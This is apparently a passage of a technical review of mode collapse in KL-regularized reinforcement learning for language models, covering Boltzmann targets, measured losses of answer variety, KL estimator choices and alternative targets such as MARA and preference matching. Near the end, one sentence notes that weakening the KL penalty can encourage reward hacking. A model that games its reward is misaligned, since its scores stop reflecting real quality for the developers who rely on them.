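### Reward gaps between equally likely answers

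If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their relative probability depends only on the reward gap for a given β. GX-Chen and colleagues use a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The better answer is then e^100 times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it keeps the probability of every answer the reference model can give above zero. The Boltzmann target does have this property, but an answer with a probability of one in 10^43 will almost never be sampled.

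How extreme these numbers are depends on the scale of the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y1) − r(y2)) equals the odds that people prefer y1 to y2, so the rule becomes

target odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

Suppose people choose y1 over y2 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reference model produces both equally often, the target at β = 1 produces y1 1.5 times as often as y2. At β = 0.1, the DPO default, it produces y1 1.5^10 times as often, or about 58 times. A reward gap of 0.1 means people choose y1 only 52.5% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the target still produces y1 2.7 times as often as y2.

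### Equally good answers keep their old proportions

When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the target keeps their reference ratio at every β. B and C have equal rewards, so B stays two and a half times as likely as C throughout the four-answer example.

Exact ties are rare with a reward model but normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. As β shrinks, the target approaches 90% for the common method and 10% for the rare one. Both probabilities double, and their ratio stays 9 to 1 whatever the value of β.

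GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another way the objective produces collapse. I think the formula supports a weaker claim. A target that keeps the reference ratios is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model, so it concentrates on one solution only if the reference model already gave that solution a much higher probability than the others. The introduction to their first version includes this condition, but the abstract omits it and calls the targets "unimodal". The final version, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drops that word from the abstract and says that the probability concentrates on a single high-reward region. When rewards are equal, this too is true only if the reference model's probability was already concentrated there.

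### β as a switch between common and high-scoring answers

Often a common answer y1 has a lower reward than a rare answer y2. The two terms then pull in opposite directions, and they cancel at exactly one temperature:

β = ( r(y2) − r(y1) ) / ( log π_ref(y1) − log π_ref(y2) ).

The target favours the common answer above this value of β and the higher-scoring one below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Two of the reward peaks had values of 0.75 and 1.0, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 respectively. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. When they trained policies at several temperatures, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

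Both answers remain likely near the value of β at which the more likely answer changes. In the target, the common answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the higher-scoring answer at β = 0.15, and the higher-scoring answer is about 1.8 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.10. By β = 0.01, the higher-scoring answer is favored by about ten billion to one. A developer who wanted both answers to appear regularly would have to keep β above roughly 0.06, where the common answer appears a tenth as often as the higher-scoring one.

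With more than two answers, each pair has its own switching point. In the four-answer example, D overtakes A at β = 0.80 and B at β = 0.62. At β = 0.62, the target gives A 16.7%, B and D 34.7% each, and C 13.9%. B and D are equally likely even though D has the higher reward, and C is less likely than B even though people like them equally. No value of β gives all three good answers similar probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues propose an alternative target that changes the rewards to achieve this.

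### The direction of the KL divergence

People often attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence instead. Optimizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a policy that minimizes it can settle on one peak of a target that has several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives this as the reason existing training methods lose variety.

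GX-Chen and colleagues show that the direction of the KL divergence changes the final result only if the model cannot represent the target, which limits where that explanation applies. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL put the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretched it over both. When they instead fitted a distribution that could take any shape, both directions recovered both peaks.

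A large language model is much closer to the flexible distribution than to the bell curve, though nobody has shown that it can represent every Boltzmann target. The direction of the KL divergence could also affect a run that stops before the optimum. But if the target gives one answer nearly all the probability, fitting it more closely in either direction leads to the same lack of variety.

### Measured losses of variety

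To measure variety, a researcher has to decide when two answers count as different. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) avoid judgement calls by using problems whose solutions a program can tell apart. Their benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and constrained planning. The program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses.

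The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. It is zero if a model always uses the same solution, and 0.5 if it divides its correct answers evenly between two. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, it does not rise merely because a model is right more often.

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three RLVR algorithms in each of the five domains, using five random seeds. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest loss was in Python, where the model found more than one correct solution to 73 of 128 held-out problems before training and to as few as 22 afterwards. They saw the same pattern in models of other sizes.

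Leading commercial models also repeat themselves on these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. Every answer was correct, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The Python problems have several hundred valid solutions on average, but about 500 attempts found between one and four. These figures cover only the finished models, not the same models before post-training, so they can't show how much of the repetition post-training caused.

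ModeBench uses verifiable rewards. The results of GX-Chen and colleagues are less clear for rewards based on preferences. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on a separate set of creative prompts.

| Model | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
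| After RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that compare each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. Variety of meaning fell by about an eighth, variety of phrasing rose, and the change in the number of distinct kinds of answer was well within the statistical error of about 0.25. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but it shows that the result can depend on what the researcher counts as variety.

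The ModeBench losses are much clearer, and the Boltzmann target does not explain them. All correct answers to a problem earn the same reward, so the target keeps their reference proportions, and the chance that two correct answers differ should stay the same. Newly solved problems entering the calculation could explain part of a change in the average, but not the fall from 73 to 22 in the number of Python problems with several solutions. D'Aliberti and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which the training process produces concentration and equal rewards alone do not favour it.

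GX-Chen and colleagues found something similar when they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one run ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model almost never said 2, these runs were far more concentrated on one answer than their target.

### Why training can overshoot its target

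An ideal training process would not do this. Suppose each update were an exact exponential tilt of the current policy, with a penalty weight of 10 for moving away from it. Because successive tilts add up, ten updates would produce the β = 1 target and forty would produce the β = 0.25 target, even without a penalty for distance from the original model. Stopping early would then have the same effect as choosing a larger β. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update of this kind multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

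Ordinary policy-gradient training behaves differently because it learns from answers the model samples, so more probable answers contribute to more updates. In the simplest case, the model stores a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each answer. On average, an update changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. In the four-answer example, the average reward starts at 0.45, so the changes are −0.270 for A, 0.138 for B, 0.055 for C and 0.078 for D. B's logit rises more than that of D, the best answer, because B is sampled five times as often. With a learning rate of 1, one such update also raises the ratio of B's probability to C's from 2.5 to about 2.7, although their rewards are equal.

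D'Aliberti and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop. A solution with a small early advantage gets more reinforcement, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again. Other solutions can become so rare in the samples that training has little chance to bring them back.

The KL penalty counteracts this loop. If B becomes too common relative to C, its penalty rises, and exact training for long enough would restore the original ratio. But the correction is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001, a ratio three times too large changes the comparison between the two answers by only about 0.001 units of reward, which training noise can easily outweigh. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs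 careful tuning.

Some recipes for training reasoning models, such as DAPO (2025), omit the KL penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that is always correct is then optimal, whether it uses one correct solution or ten. The target is no longer unique, so the training process alone determines how probability is distributed among the correct solutions.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* by training a very small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the number of different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts kept falling. Eventually it gave only one path for each pair of endpoints, and by then its accuracy on new problems had begun to decline. With a penalty, its paths stayed more varied,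 but it made more mistakes on the training problems.

Random sampling can make variety keep falling even when every answer is already correct. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 50% of the time each, and an update based on a few samples moves the split to 60/40, with equal chance of favoring either answer. On average neither answer gains, but the policy's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls over repeated updates, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. Their theorem also predicts a fall when every answer gets a reward of −1, though one might expect that reward to push a model away from its most common answers.

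This does not apply to every algorithm. Wang, Shen and colleagues analyse a version that reinforces every correct answer, whereas Dr. GRPO, one of the algorithms in the ModeBench experiments, does not update the model on a group of samples that are all correct. With Dr. GRPO, the model can therefore lose variety only while it is still making mistakes.

Turner and Einhorn had also blamed the update earlier, but for a different reason, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They consider a model that can complete a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. PPO compares each reward with a running estimate of the reward the model usually gets. Each time the model produces "party", the estimate drops, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it and PPO raises the probability of "wedding" again. In their worked example, that probability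 goes from 50% to 88% in four steps and eventually approaches 100%.

Turner and Einhorn suggest comparing each reward with an estimate of the reward for that word instead. The boosts stop once the estimates are accurate, and the final policy gives "wedding" a probability of a little over 60%. In this simple setting, their method adds the reward to the model's original logits, which gives the Boltzmann target at β = 1 without any KL penalty.

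I don't think this example shows that PPO's update is at fault. With unequal rewards and no penalty, "always wedding" is the optimum, so PPO is converging on the correct solution. If that result is undesirable, the fault is in the objective. The experimental support for the new rule is also thin. A tiny transformer trained with it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma avoided settling on one strategy, but its behaviour varied between runs and may have been drifting towards random choice. Turner later added that other evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

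### When the penalty is not the one intended

Even with a KL penalty, training may move the model toward a target other than the Boltzmann distribution. Developers can't compute the exact divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from sampled ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average and still push the model in the wrong direction.

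The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each token the model samples. If developers subtract K1 from the reward, training follows the intended penalty. If they instead put it into the loss function and differentiate it directly, its gradient averages to zero, so the run has no effective penalty whatever the value of β. This happens because the derivative of K1 is the derivative of log π, which averages to zero over the model's own samples because probabilities sum to one.

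Many GRPO implementations add another KL estimate, K3, to the loss. K3 is u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π. Shah and colleagues show that this amounts to a forward KL penalty on each token, whose optimum differs from the Boltzmann target.

They compared these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and otherwise gave results similar to training without a penalty. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material. For Llama, it was about 16% and 4%.

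Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not variety, so their results don't show how much variety each choice preserves. But the results do imply that two models trained with "a KL penalty of 0.05" may have had different targets, or that one may have had no penalty at all. To use the log-ratio formula on a real model, we need to know how its developers implemented the penalty.

### A preference for typical text

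The preference data could also cause the loss of variety, because labellers may favour familiar, predictable wording even when a less typical answer is just as good. "Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" proposes this explanation, along with a method that prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities.

The log-ratio shows how much a small bias could matter. Suppose the reward model learns

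r(y) = q(y) + α · log π_ref(y),

where q is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the labellers' preference for typical text, with the reference model's probability as the measure of how typical it is. Substituting this into the target formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β).

The target raises the reference ratio of two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β, so they no longer keep that ratio. In the example, B and C have equal quality and a reference ratio of 2.5. If α is 0.1, labellers choose B about 52% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from an even split in a small sample. But at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and B becomes 6.25 times as likely as C.

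This account is compatible with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues. It explains why equally good answers might get slightly different rewards, and dividing by β then makes that difference large. It also predicts that lowering β will make a model's answers more typical, whereas if the rewards were exactly equal, changing β would not affect the ratio of the answers' probabilities.

A bias in labellers can't be the whole explanation, because variety also fell in the ModeBench training and the experiment with 1 and 2, neither of which used labellers. Such a bias remains plausible for models trained on preferences, and it could act alongside the feedback loop in training. Testing for it would require pairs of answers that are equal in quality and differ only in their probability under the reference model. Such pairs are hard to find because typical wording is often easier to read, and a labeller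 who prefers it for that reason is judging quality correctly.

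## Targets that spread probability over all good answers

Many prompts have several acceptable answers, and a developer may want the model to use all of them. The Boltzmann target is poorly suited to this because it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for equally good answers and turns small reward gaps into large differences in probability. Other targets divide the probability more evenly. The table shows them for the four-answer example, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

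| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.883 |
| Filter: reward at least 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Equal shares above a threshold of 1, β = 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Proportional to reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to reward plus 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

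### Keeping the answers that pass a test

A filter removes every answer that fails a test and rescales the rest:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · b(y) / P,

where b(y) is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and P is the reference policy's total probability of passing. With the test "reward at least 1", P is 0.40.

Of all the policies that never give a failing answer, this one is the closest to the reference. For any such policy π,

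KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + log(1/P).

The last term, 0.92 in the example, is unavoidable for any π that never fails. The other term is zero only when π is the filtered distribution.

With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the Boltzmann target approaches this filter as β shrinks, although at β = 0.25 A still has 2.7% of the probability. A developer can apply the filter twice without changing the result, but applying the same reward twice has the same effect as halving β.

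Generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to requirements on the model's output as a whole. For example, a developer might want half of the biographies a model writes to be about women. This requirement applies to the proportion across many biographies, so the target is the distribution closest to the original model among those that meet it on average. This distribution is an exponential tilt of the original model, and the requirement determines the tilt's strength. If D had to make up half of the answers in the example, its weight would grow by a factor of 19 relative to the others, giving A 32%, B 13%, C 5% and D 50%. The developer chooses the proportion directly and the multiplier is calculated from it, whereas in RLHF the proportions follow from the developer's choice of β.

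The easiest way to train towards a filter is to sample answers, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, which train a model on its own high-scoring answers, roughly this way.

Filtering removes bad answers but doesn't make rare good answers more likely relative to common good ones. B remains five times as likely as D, although D has the higher reward.

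### Equal shares above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues designed a target that gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards in the training objective.

The developer first picks a threshold τ. Answers with rewards below τ keep them. Among the answers at or above τ, the one most likely under the reference policy becomes the anchor, z. Every answer y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

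r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

The second term is a bonus for being rarer than the anchor, and its size exactly offsets the disadvantage that a rare answer has in the Boltzmann formula. Substituting r̄ into that formula gives

π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so all the good answers have equal weight.

With τ = 1 and β = 0.25, the anchor in the example is B, which keeps its reward of 1. C's reward rises to 1 + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.10) = 1.23. D's reward falls from 2 to 1 + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.05) = 1.40, because MARA replaces D's extra reward with a smaller bonus for rarity. B, C and D now each have weight 13.65, compared with 0.60 for A.

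β no longer affects how the good answers compare with one another. It still determines how often the model gives a bad one. At β = 1, A gets 23% and the others 26% each.

In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from a batch of sampled answers. When the reward's range is not known in advance, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

### How well equal shares worked in practice

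GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on a task in which Qwen2.5-3B must produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Ordinary training had ended with a single answer in all but one run. With MARA, many runs learned the required format and produced the two numbers about equally often. This held for several values of β, and the rewards matched those of ordinary training. The task is an ideal case for MARA because the threshold is obvious and there are only two good answers.

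The creative-writing experiment with Qwen3-1.7B is a harder test. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to RLOO and also scored the answers with a second reward model not used in training.

| Training method | Score from second reward model | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
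| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Variety of meaning did not improve, and neither version of MARA brought it back to its value before training, 0.220. The reverse-KL version's gains over RLOO in score and in distinct kinds of answer are small compared with the statistical error. The forward-KL version's gains are about twice the error, which is better evidence, but they are less closely tied to the theory, because the bonus formula comes from the reverse-KL target. Under a forward penalty, the bonus would not make good answers equally likely. An alternative version of the algorithm would make them equally likely, because it has no bonus and instead gives every good answer both the anchor's reward and the anchor's reference probability. In their summary of the published paper, GX-Chen and colleagues say that MARA improves diversity with no loss of quality, as the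 theory predicts, but for creative writing that depends on the measure of diversity.

The remaining experiment compared MARA with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, in drug discovery. A chemical language model wrote molecules as strings of text, and the reward combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis. On one task, REINVENT found an average of 6,569 different molecules scoring above 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. At a stricter cutoff of 0.85, the averages were 1,614 and 1,796. On a second task, MARA found about 4% more molecules at the lower cutoff and about 12% more at the higher one. With only five runs per method, some of these differences could be due to chance.

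MARA did not find more structurally distinct groups of molecules than REINVENT. On the first task at the lower cutoff, it found 59 groups to REINVENT's 67, and the other comparisons were nearly level. A target that equalizes probability across individual strings can produce many slight variations on one structure.

### Shares in proportion to reward

Another target drops both the exponential and the reference policy, and gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, the rewards add up to 4, so D gets a probability of one half and B and C get one quarter each.

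These proportions depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but D falls to 37.5% and A rises from 0% to 12.5%. Comparisons do not fix a reward's zero point, so a reward fitted to them cannot determine this target. The rule also cannot handle negative rewards. It is better suited to scores with a real zero, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes.

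Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a family of methods built for targets of this kind. They treat writing an answer as a flow through a branching network. Training adjusts the flow until the amount entering each unfinished answer equals the amount leaving it, and the amount reaching each finished answer equals its reward. Suppose one first word leads to answers A and B, and another leads to C and D. The two branches must carry flows of 1 and 3, so the model takes the second branch 75% of the time. On that branch it chooses D over C two times in three, which gives D its target probability of 50%.

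A GFlowNet can also be trained towards other targets. Setting its "reward" to π_ref · exp(r/β) trains it to sample from the Boltzmann distribution. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* proves that one GFlowNet objective for fine-tuning is equivalent to an existing reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty.

FlowRL (2025) is a GFlowNet-based method for training reasoning models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes it as learning an estimate of the partition function and fitting the policy to a Boltzmann target by reverse KL. The target probabilities are therefore proportional to the exponential of the reward, although the method's name suggests they are proportional to the reward itself.

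### Dividing the reward by the frequency

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu aim to make each answer's probability truly proportional to its reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its probability under the current policy. Ordinary training reinforces a common answer more often than a rare one, and the division cancels this advantage.

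In the simple case where the model stores one logit per answer, the average update to an answer's logit is

r(y) − π(y) · Σ r,

where Σ r is the sum of all the rewards. The updates stop when π(y) equals the answer's share of that sum. Starting from the reference policy in the example, they are −2.4 for A, 0 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.8 for D. B does not move because it already has the 25% it should end up with. Under the ordinary update from the same starting point, B's logit rose more than D's.

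The average of r/π over the policy's own answers is Σ r for any policy, so training cannot increase it. The method works because training treats the π in the denominator as a constant when computing the update. The average update is then Σ r times the average update from supervised training on answers drawn in proportion to their rewards.

An implementation has to estimate the probabilities, and Sinha and colleagues use each answer's frequency within a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and 4 give another, dividing by 0.75 and 0.25 turns each sample's reward of 1 into 1.33 for the first answer and 4 for the second, so each answer gets a total of 16. They set a minimum for the divisor to avoid enormous rewards for rare answers.

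They added this to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems for which a program can list every valid solution. Each trained model's score is the percentage of valid solutions it found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

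These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative writing, but the causal-graph result is sensitive to settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum divisor, the score ranged from 17.6, barely above GRPO's, to 43.9, which is the score shown in the table. Larger groups did not reliably improve the score.

Sinha and colleagues also report large gains in molecule design, but their baseline is hard to interpret. On one task, their REINVENT runs had not found 100 molecules scoring above 0.80 after 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs needed about 1,400 evaluations to do so on a task with the same name and cutoff, so the two papers' improvements cannot be compared.

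Inverse probability scaling equalizes the probabilities of outcomes, whereas MARA equalizes those of individual strings. In one test on a grid, two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO went almost entirely to the easier destination, while the scaled version visited both about equally, although it still used only a few of the paths to each. The method requires a program that can recognize when two responses reach the same outcome. If the task is to write an essay, all 16 samples will probably differ, so each will have a frequency of 1/16, and dividing by frequency will multiply every reward by the same number. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the method would have no effect.

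### When the direction of the fit matters

If the model can represent the target, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, but the choice between them can still affect whether training is possible and how fast it goes.

When a filter defines the target, the reverse divergence KL(π‖π*) is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer the filter forbids, which a language model almost always does. The forward divergence KL(π*‖π) is finite (0.92 for the example's reference policy), so training can reduce it step by step. Generative distributional control fits its targets by minimizing the forward divergence.

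The direction of the KL divergence also matters when a good answer has become rare. Suppose the target is the equal-shares distribution, but the current policy gives A 1.4%, B 70%, C 28.5% and D only 0.1%. A step of forward-KL training raises D's logit by an average of 0.33 times the learning rate. A reverse-KL step raises it by only about 0.006 times the learning rate, because the update is multiplied by the policy's own probability of D, so training may end before D recovers. The forward step is harder to estimate, since it requires answers drawn from the target. If a developer can only reweight the policy's own samples, D appears on average once in a thousand draws and needs a weight of more than 300 when it does.

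A forward-KL *penalty*, by contrast, replaces the term that holds the policy near the reference model, which changes the target itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked alternatives to the reverse-KL penalty as a way to preserve a model's ability to solve a problem within several attempts. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, since a new penalty can help by producing a better target.

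*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes lost variety to reverse KL and proposes a distribution-matching loss called DMPO. For each group of sampled responses, DMPO computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature, and penalizes the squared difference between these and shares computed from the model's own probabilities. The target is exponential in the reward r but leaves out the reference policy. For a group containing A, B, C and D once each, α = 1 gives target shares of 7%, 20%, 20% and 53%, so B and C get equal shares.

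For real text, the target is far less even than it appears from those numbers. To avoid penalizing long responses, DMPO computes the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. Matching the shares therefore fixes the odds per token, and for two responses of equal length, the overall odds are the per-token odds raised to the power of the number of tokens. If two 400-token responses have rewards that differ by 0.1, a perfect match at α = 1 would make the better one e^40 times as likely, rather than e^0.1 times. Equally good responses of equal length would still have equal probabilities, which the Boltzmann target does not guarantee.

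*Beyond Mode Collapse* evaluates DMPO on hard optimization puzzles, scoring each solution against one from a conventional solver. Adding the DMPO loss to GRPO raised the score from 38.4 to 43.1, but using the loss alone gave 38.5. These scores do not measure variety directly, though wider exploration might explain the better solutions. The paper reports that the DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model and interprets this as "structured diversity". I would want a count of distinct solutions before accepting that interpretation.

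### Sharpening the reference model

Sharpening, by contrast, makes the model's common answers more common without using a reward. Its target is π_ref raised to a power above one and rescaled. Squaring the example's reference probabilities gives A 83%, B 14%, C 2% and D less than 1%.

Sharpening a model's distribution toward its most likely answer helps when that answer is usually right, and some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mostly in this way. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested the idea by training the same small models on mathematics to maximize either the base model's own log-probability or correctness.

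During sharpening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on a standard test peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Training on correctness gave a final score of 66.9%. The score fell because sharpening favoured short answers. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so the most probable responses tend to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues removed the end-of-text marker from the calculation and fixed the length, the final score with sharpening was 60.0%.

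Sharpening without further training was sometimes competitive on these tests. On harder competition problems with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on correctness did best. Favouring a rare good answer takes some evidence that it is good, but sharpening uses only the model's existing probabilities, which already rate that answer as unlikely.

### The price of spreading out

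Filters and MARA need a threshold, and small reward errors near it can have large effects. If the reward model scored C at 0.99 instead of 1, C's probability would fall from 25% to zero under the filter and from 33% to 16% under MARA at β = 0.25. The ordinary Boltzmann target would hardly change. If the threshold were 2, only D would pass, and MARA would give exactly the Boltzmann target.

A fixed threshold can also be too easy for one prompt and too hard for another. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each prompt, using the scores of five answers from the original model. Its method, MoDA, prompts the model to answer in six numbered roles and rewards an answer for differing in meaning from its nearest neighbour, but only if the answer passes the threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different ones, against 18 for the original.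 Leaving out the role gives a single ordinary answer, which is useful for questions of fact. MoDA doesn't specify a target distribution, so the proportions of different answers are harder to predict than with MARA. It also needs separate penalties for long answers, switching languages and formatting tricks, because these can increase measured diversity without making answers more useful.

Equal shares also depend on what counts as one answer. If D has two wordings, each with probability 0.025 under the reference model, MARA gives each wording a full share, and D's total rises from 33% to 49%. The Boltzmann target would leave the total unchanged.

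The same property makes mistakes by the reward model more dangerous. Suppose there are also 100 garbled answers, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives each a reward of 1. At β = 0.25, the Boltzmann target gives them 0.003% in total and the filter gives them 0.025%, because both keep answers rare if the reference policy rarely produces them, even when the reward model misses their errors. MARA gives them 97%, and a target proportional to reward gives them 96%. Training may never sample such answers, but if it does, MARA's bonus for rarity raises each one's reward to 4.1, well above D's 1.4. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which methods that weaken the KL penalty often find correct answers to more problems over many attempts but can make training unstable, encourage reward hacking or reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

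Even with a perfect reward model, a threshold discards information about how good the answers above it are. In the example, the average reward is 1.88 under the Boltzmann target at β = 0.25, 1.31 under MARA and 1.13 under the filter. People prefer D to B 73% of the time, yet MARA gives the two answers equal probability and the filter gives B more. Losing this information may be acceptable if the threshold separates correct programs from broken ones. For a poem or a piece of advice, most of the information in the comparisons may be about how strongly people prefer some answers above the threshold to others.

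## Matching the proportions in which people choose

Comparisons show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and a developer could use that strength to set the proportions directly. If 70% of people choose apples over oranges, a model asked to suggest a fruit could say "apples" 70% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. Their target gives each answer the probability with which people would choose it, according to the reward model:

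π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y' exp(r(x,y'))

In the four-answer example, this gives A 7%, B and C 20% each, and D 53%. The formula contains neither the reference policy nor β.

### An entropy bonus with a weight of exactly one

To find a training objective with this solution, Xiao and colleagues start from the average reward plus an unknown function R of each answer's probability:

Σ_i π_i · ( r_i + R(π_i) ),

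where π_i and r_i are the probability and reward of answer i. They look for an R that produces the choice probabilities whatever the rewards are. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

At the optimum, as with the KL penalty, the derivative of the objective with respect to π_i must be the same for every answer:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R'(π_i) = constant.

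If the optimum is the matching policy, π_i is proportional to exp(r_i), so r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R'(π) = −log π + constant,

and differentiating removes the constant:

π · R''(π) + 2R'(π) + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms together are the second derivative of π · R(π). That second derivative must equal −1/π, and integrating twice and dividing by π gives

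R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π.

Neither constant affects the optimum. C1 adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C2/π averages to C2 times the number of possible answers. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy of the policy, so the objective is

E[r(x,y)] + H(π).

Conversely, the matching policy π* is the only policy that maximizes this objective. The rearrangement used to derive the Boltzmann target turns the objective into −KL(π‖π*) + log Σ exp(r), which is largest only when π = π*.

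The entropy term must have a weight of exactly one. With a weight of α, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/α), so a 70/30 preference becomes 84/16 at α = 0.5 and 60/40 at α = 2. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning usually tunes this weight for performance, but here the Bradley–Terry scale fixes it.

Xiao and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for people who choose in proportion to some other increasing function g(r). This version requires the values of g to add up to one for each prompt. If g(r) = r, their formula gives R(π) = −π/2. When two answers have rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, the optimal policy gives them 25% and 75% of the time, which matches people's choices. With rewards of 1 and 3, people would choose in the same proportions, but the optimal policy gives the second answer every time. The exponential avoids this problem because changing the total only adds a constant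 to the logarithm.

### Why the KL penalty misses the proportions

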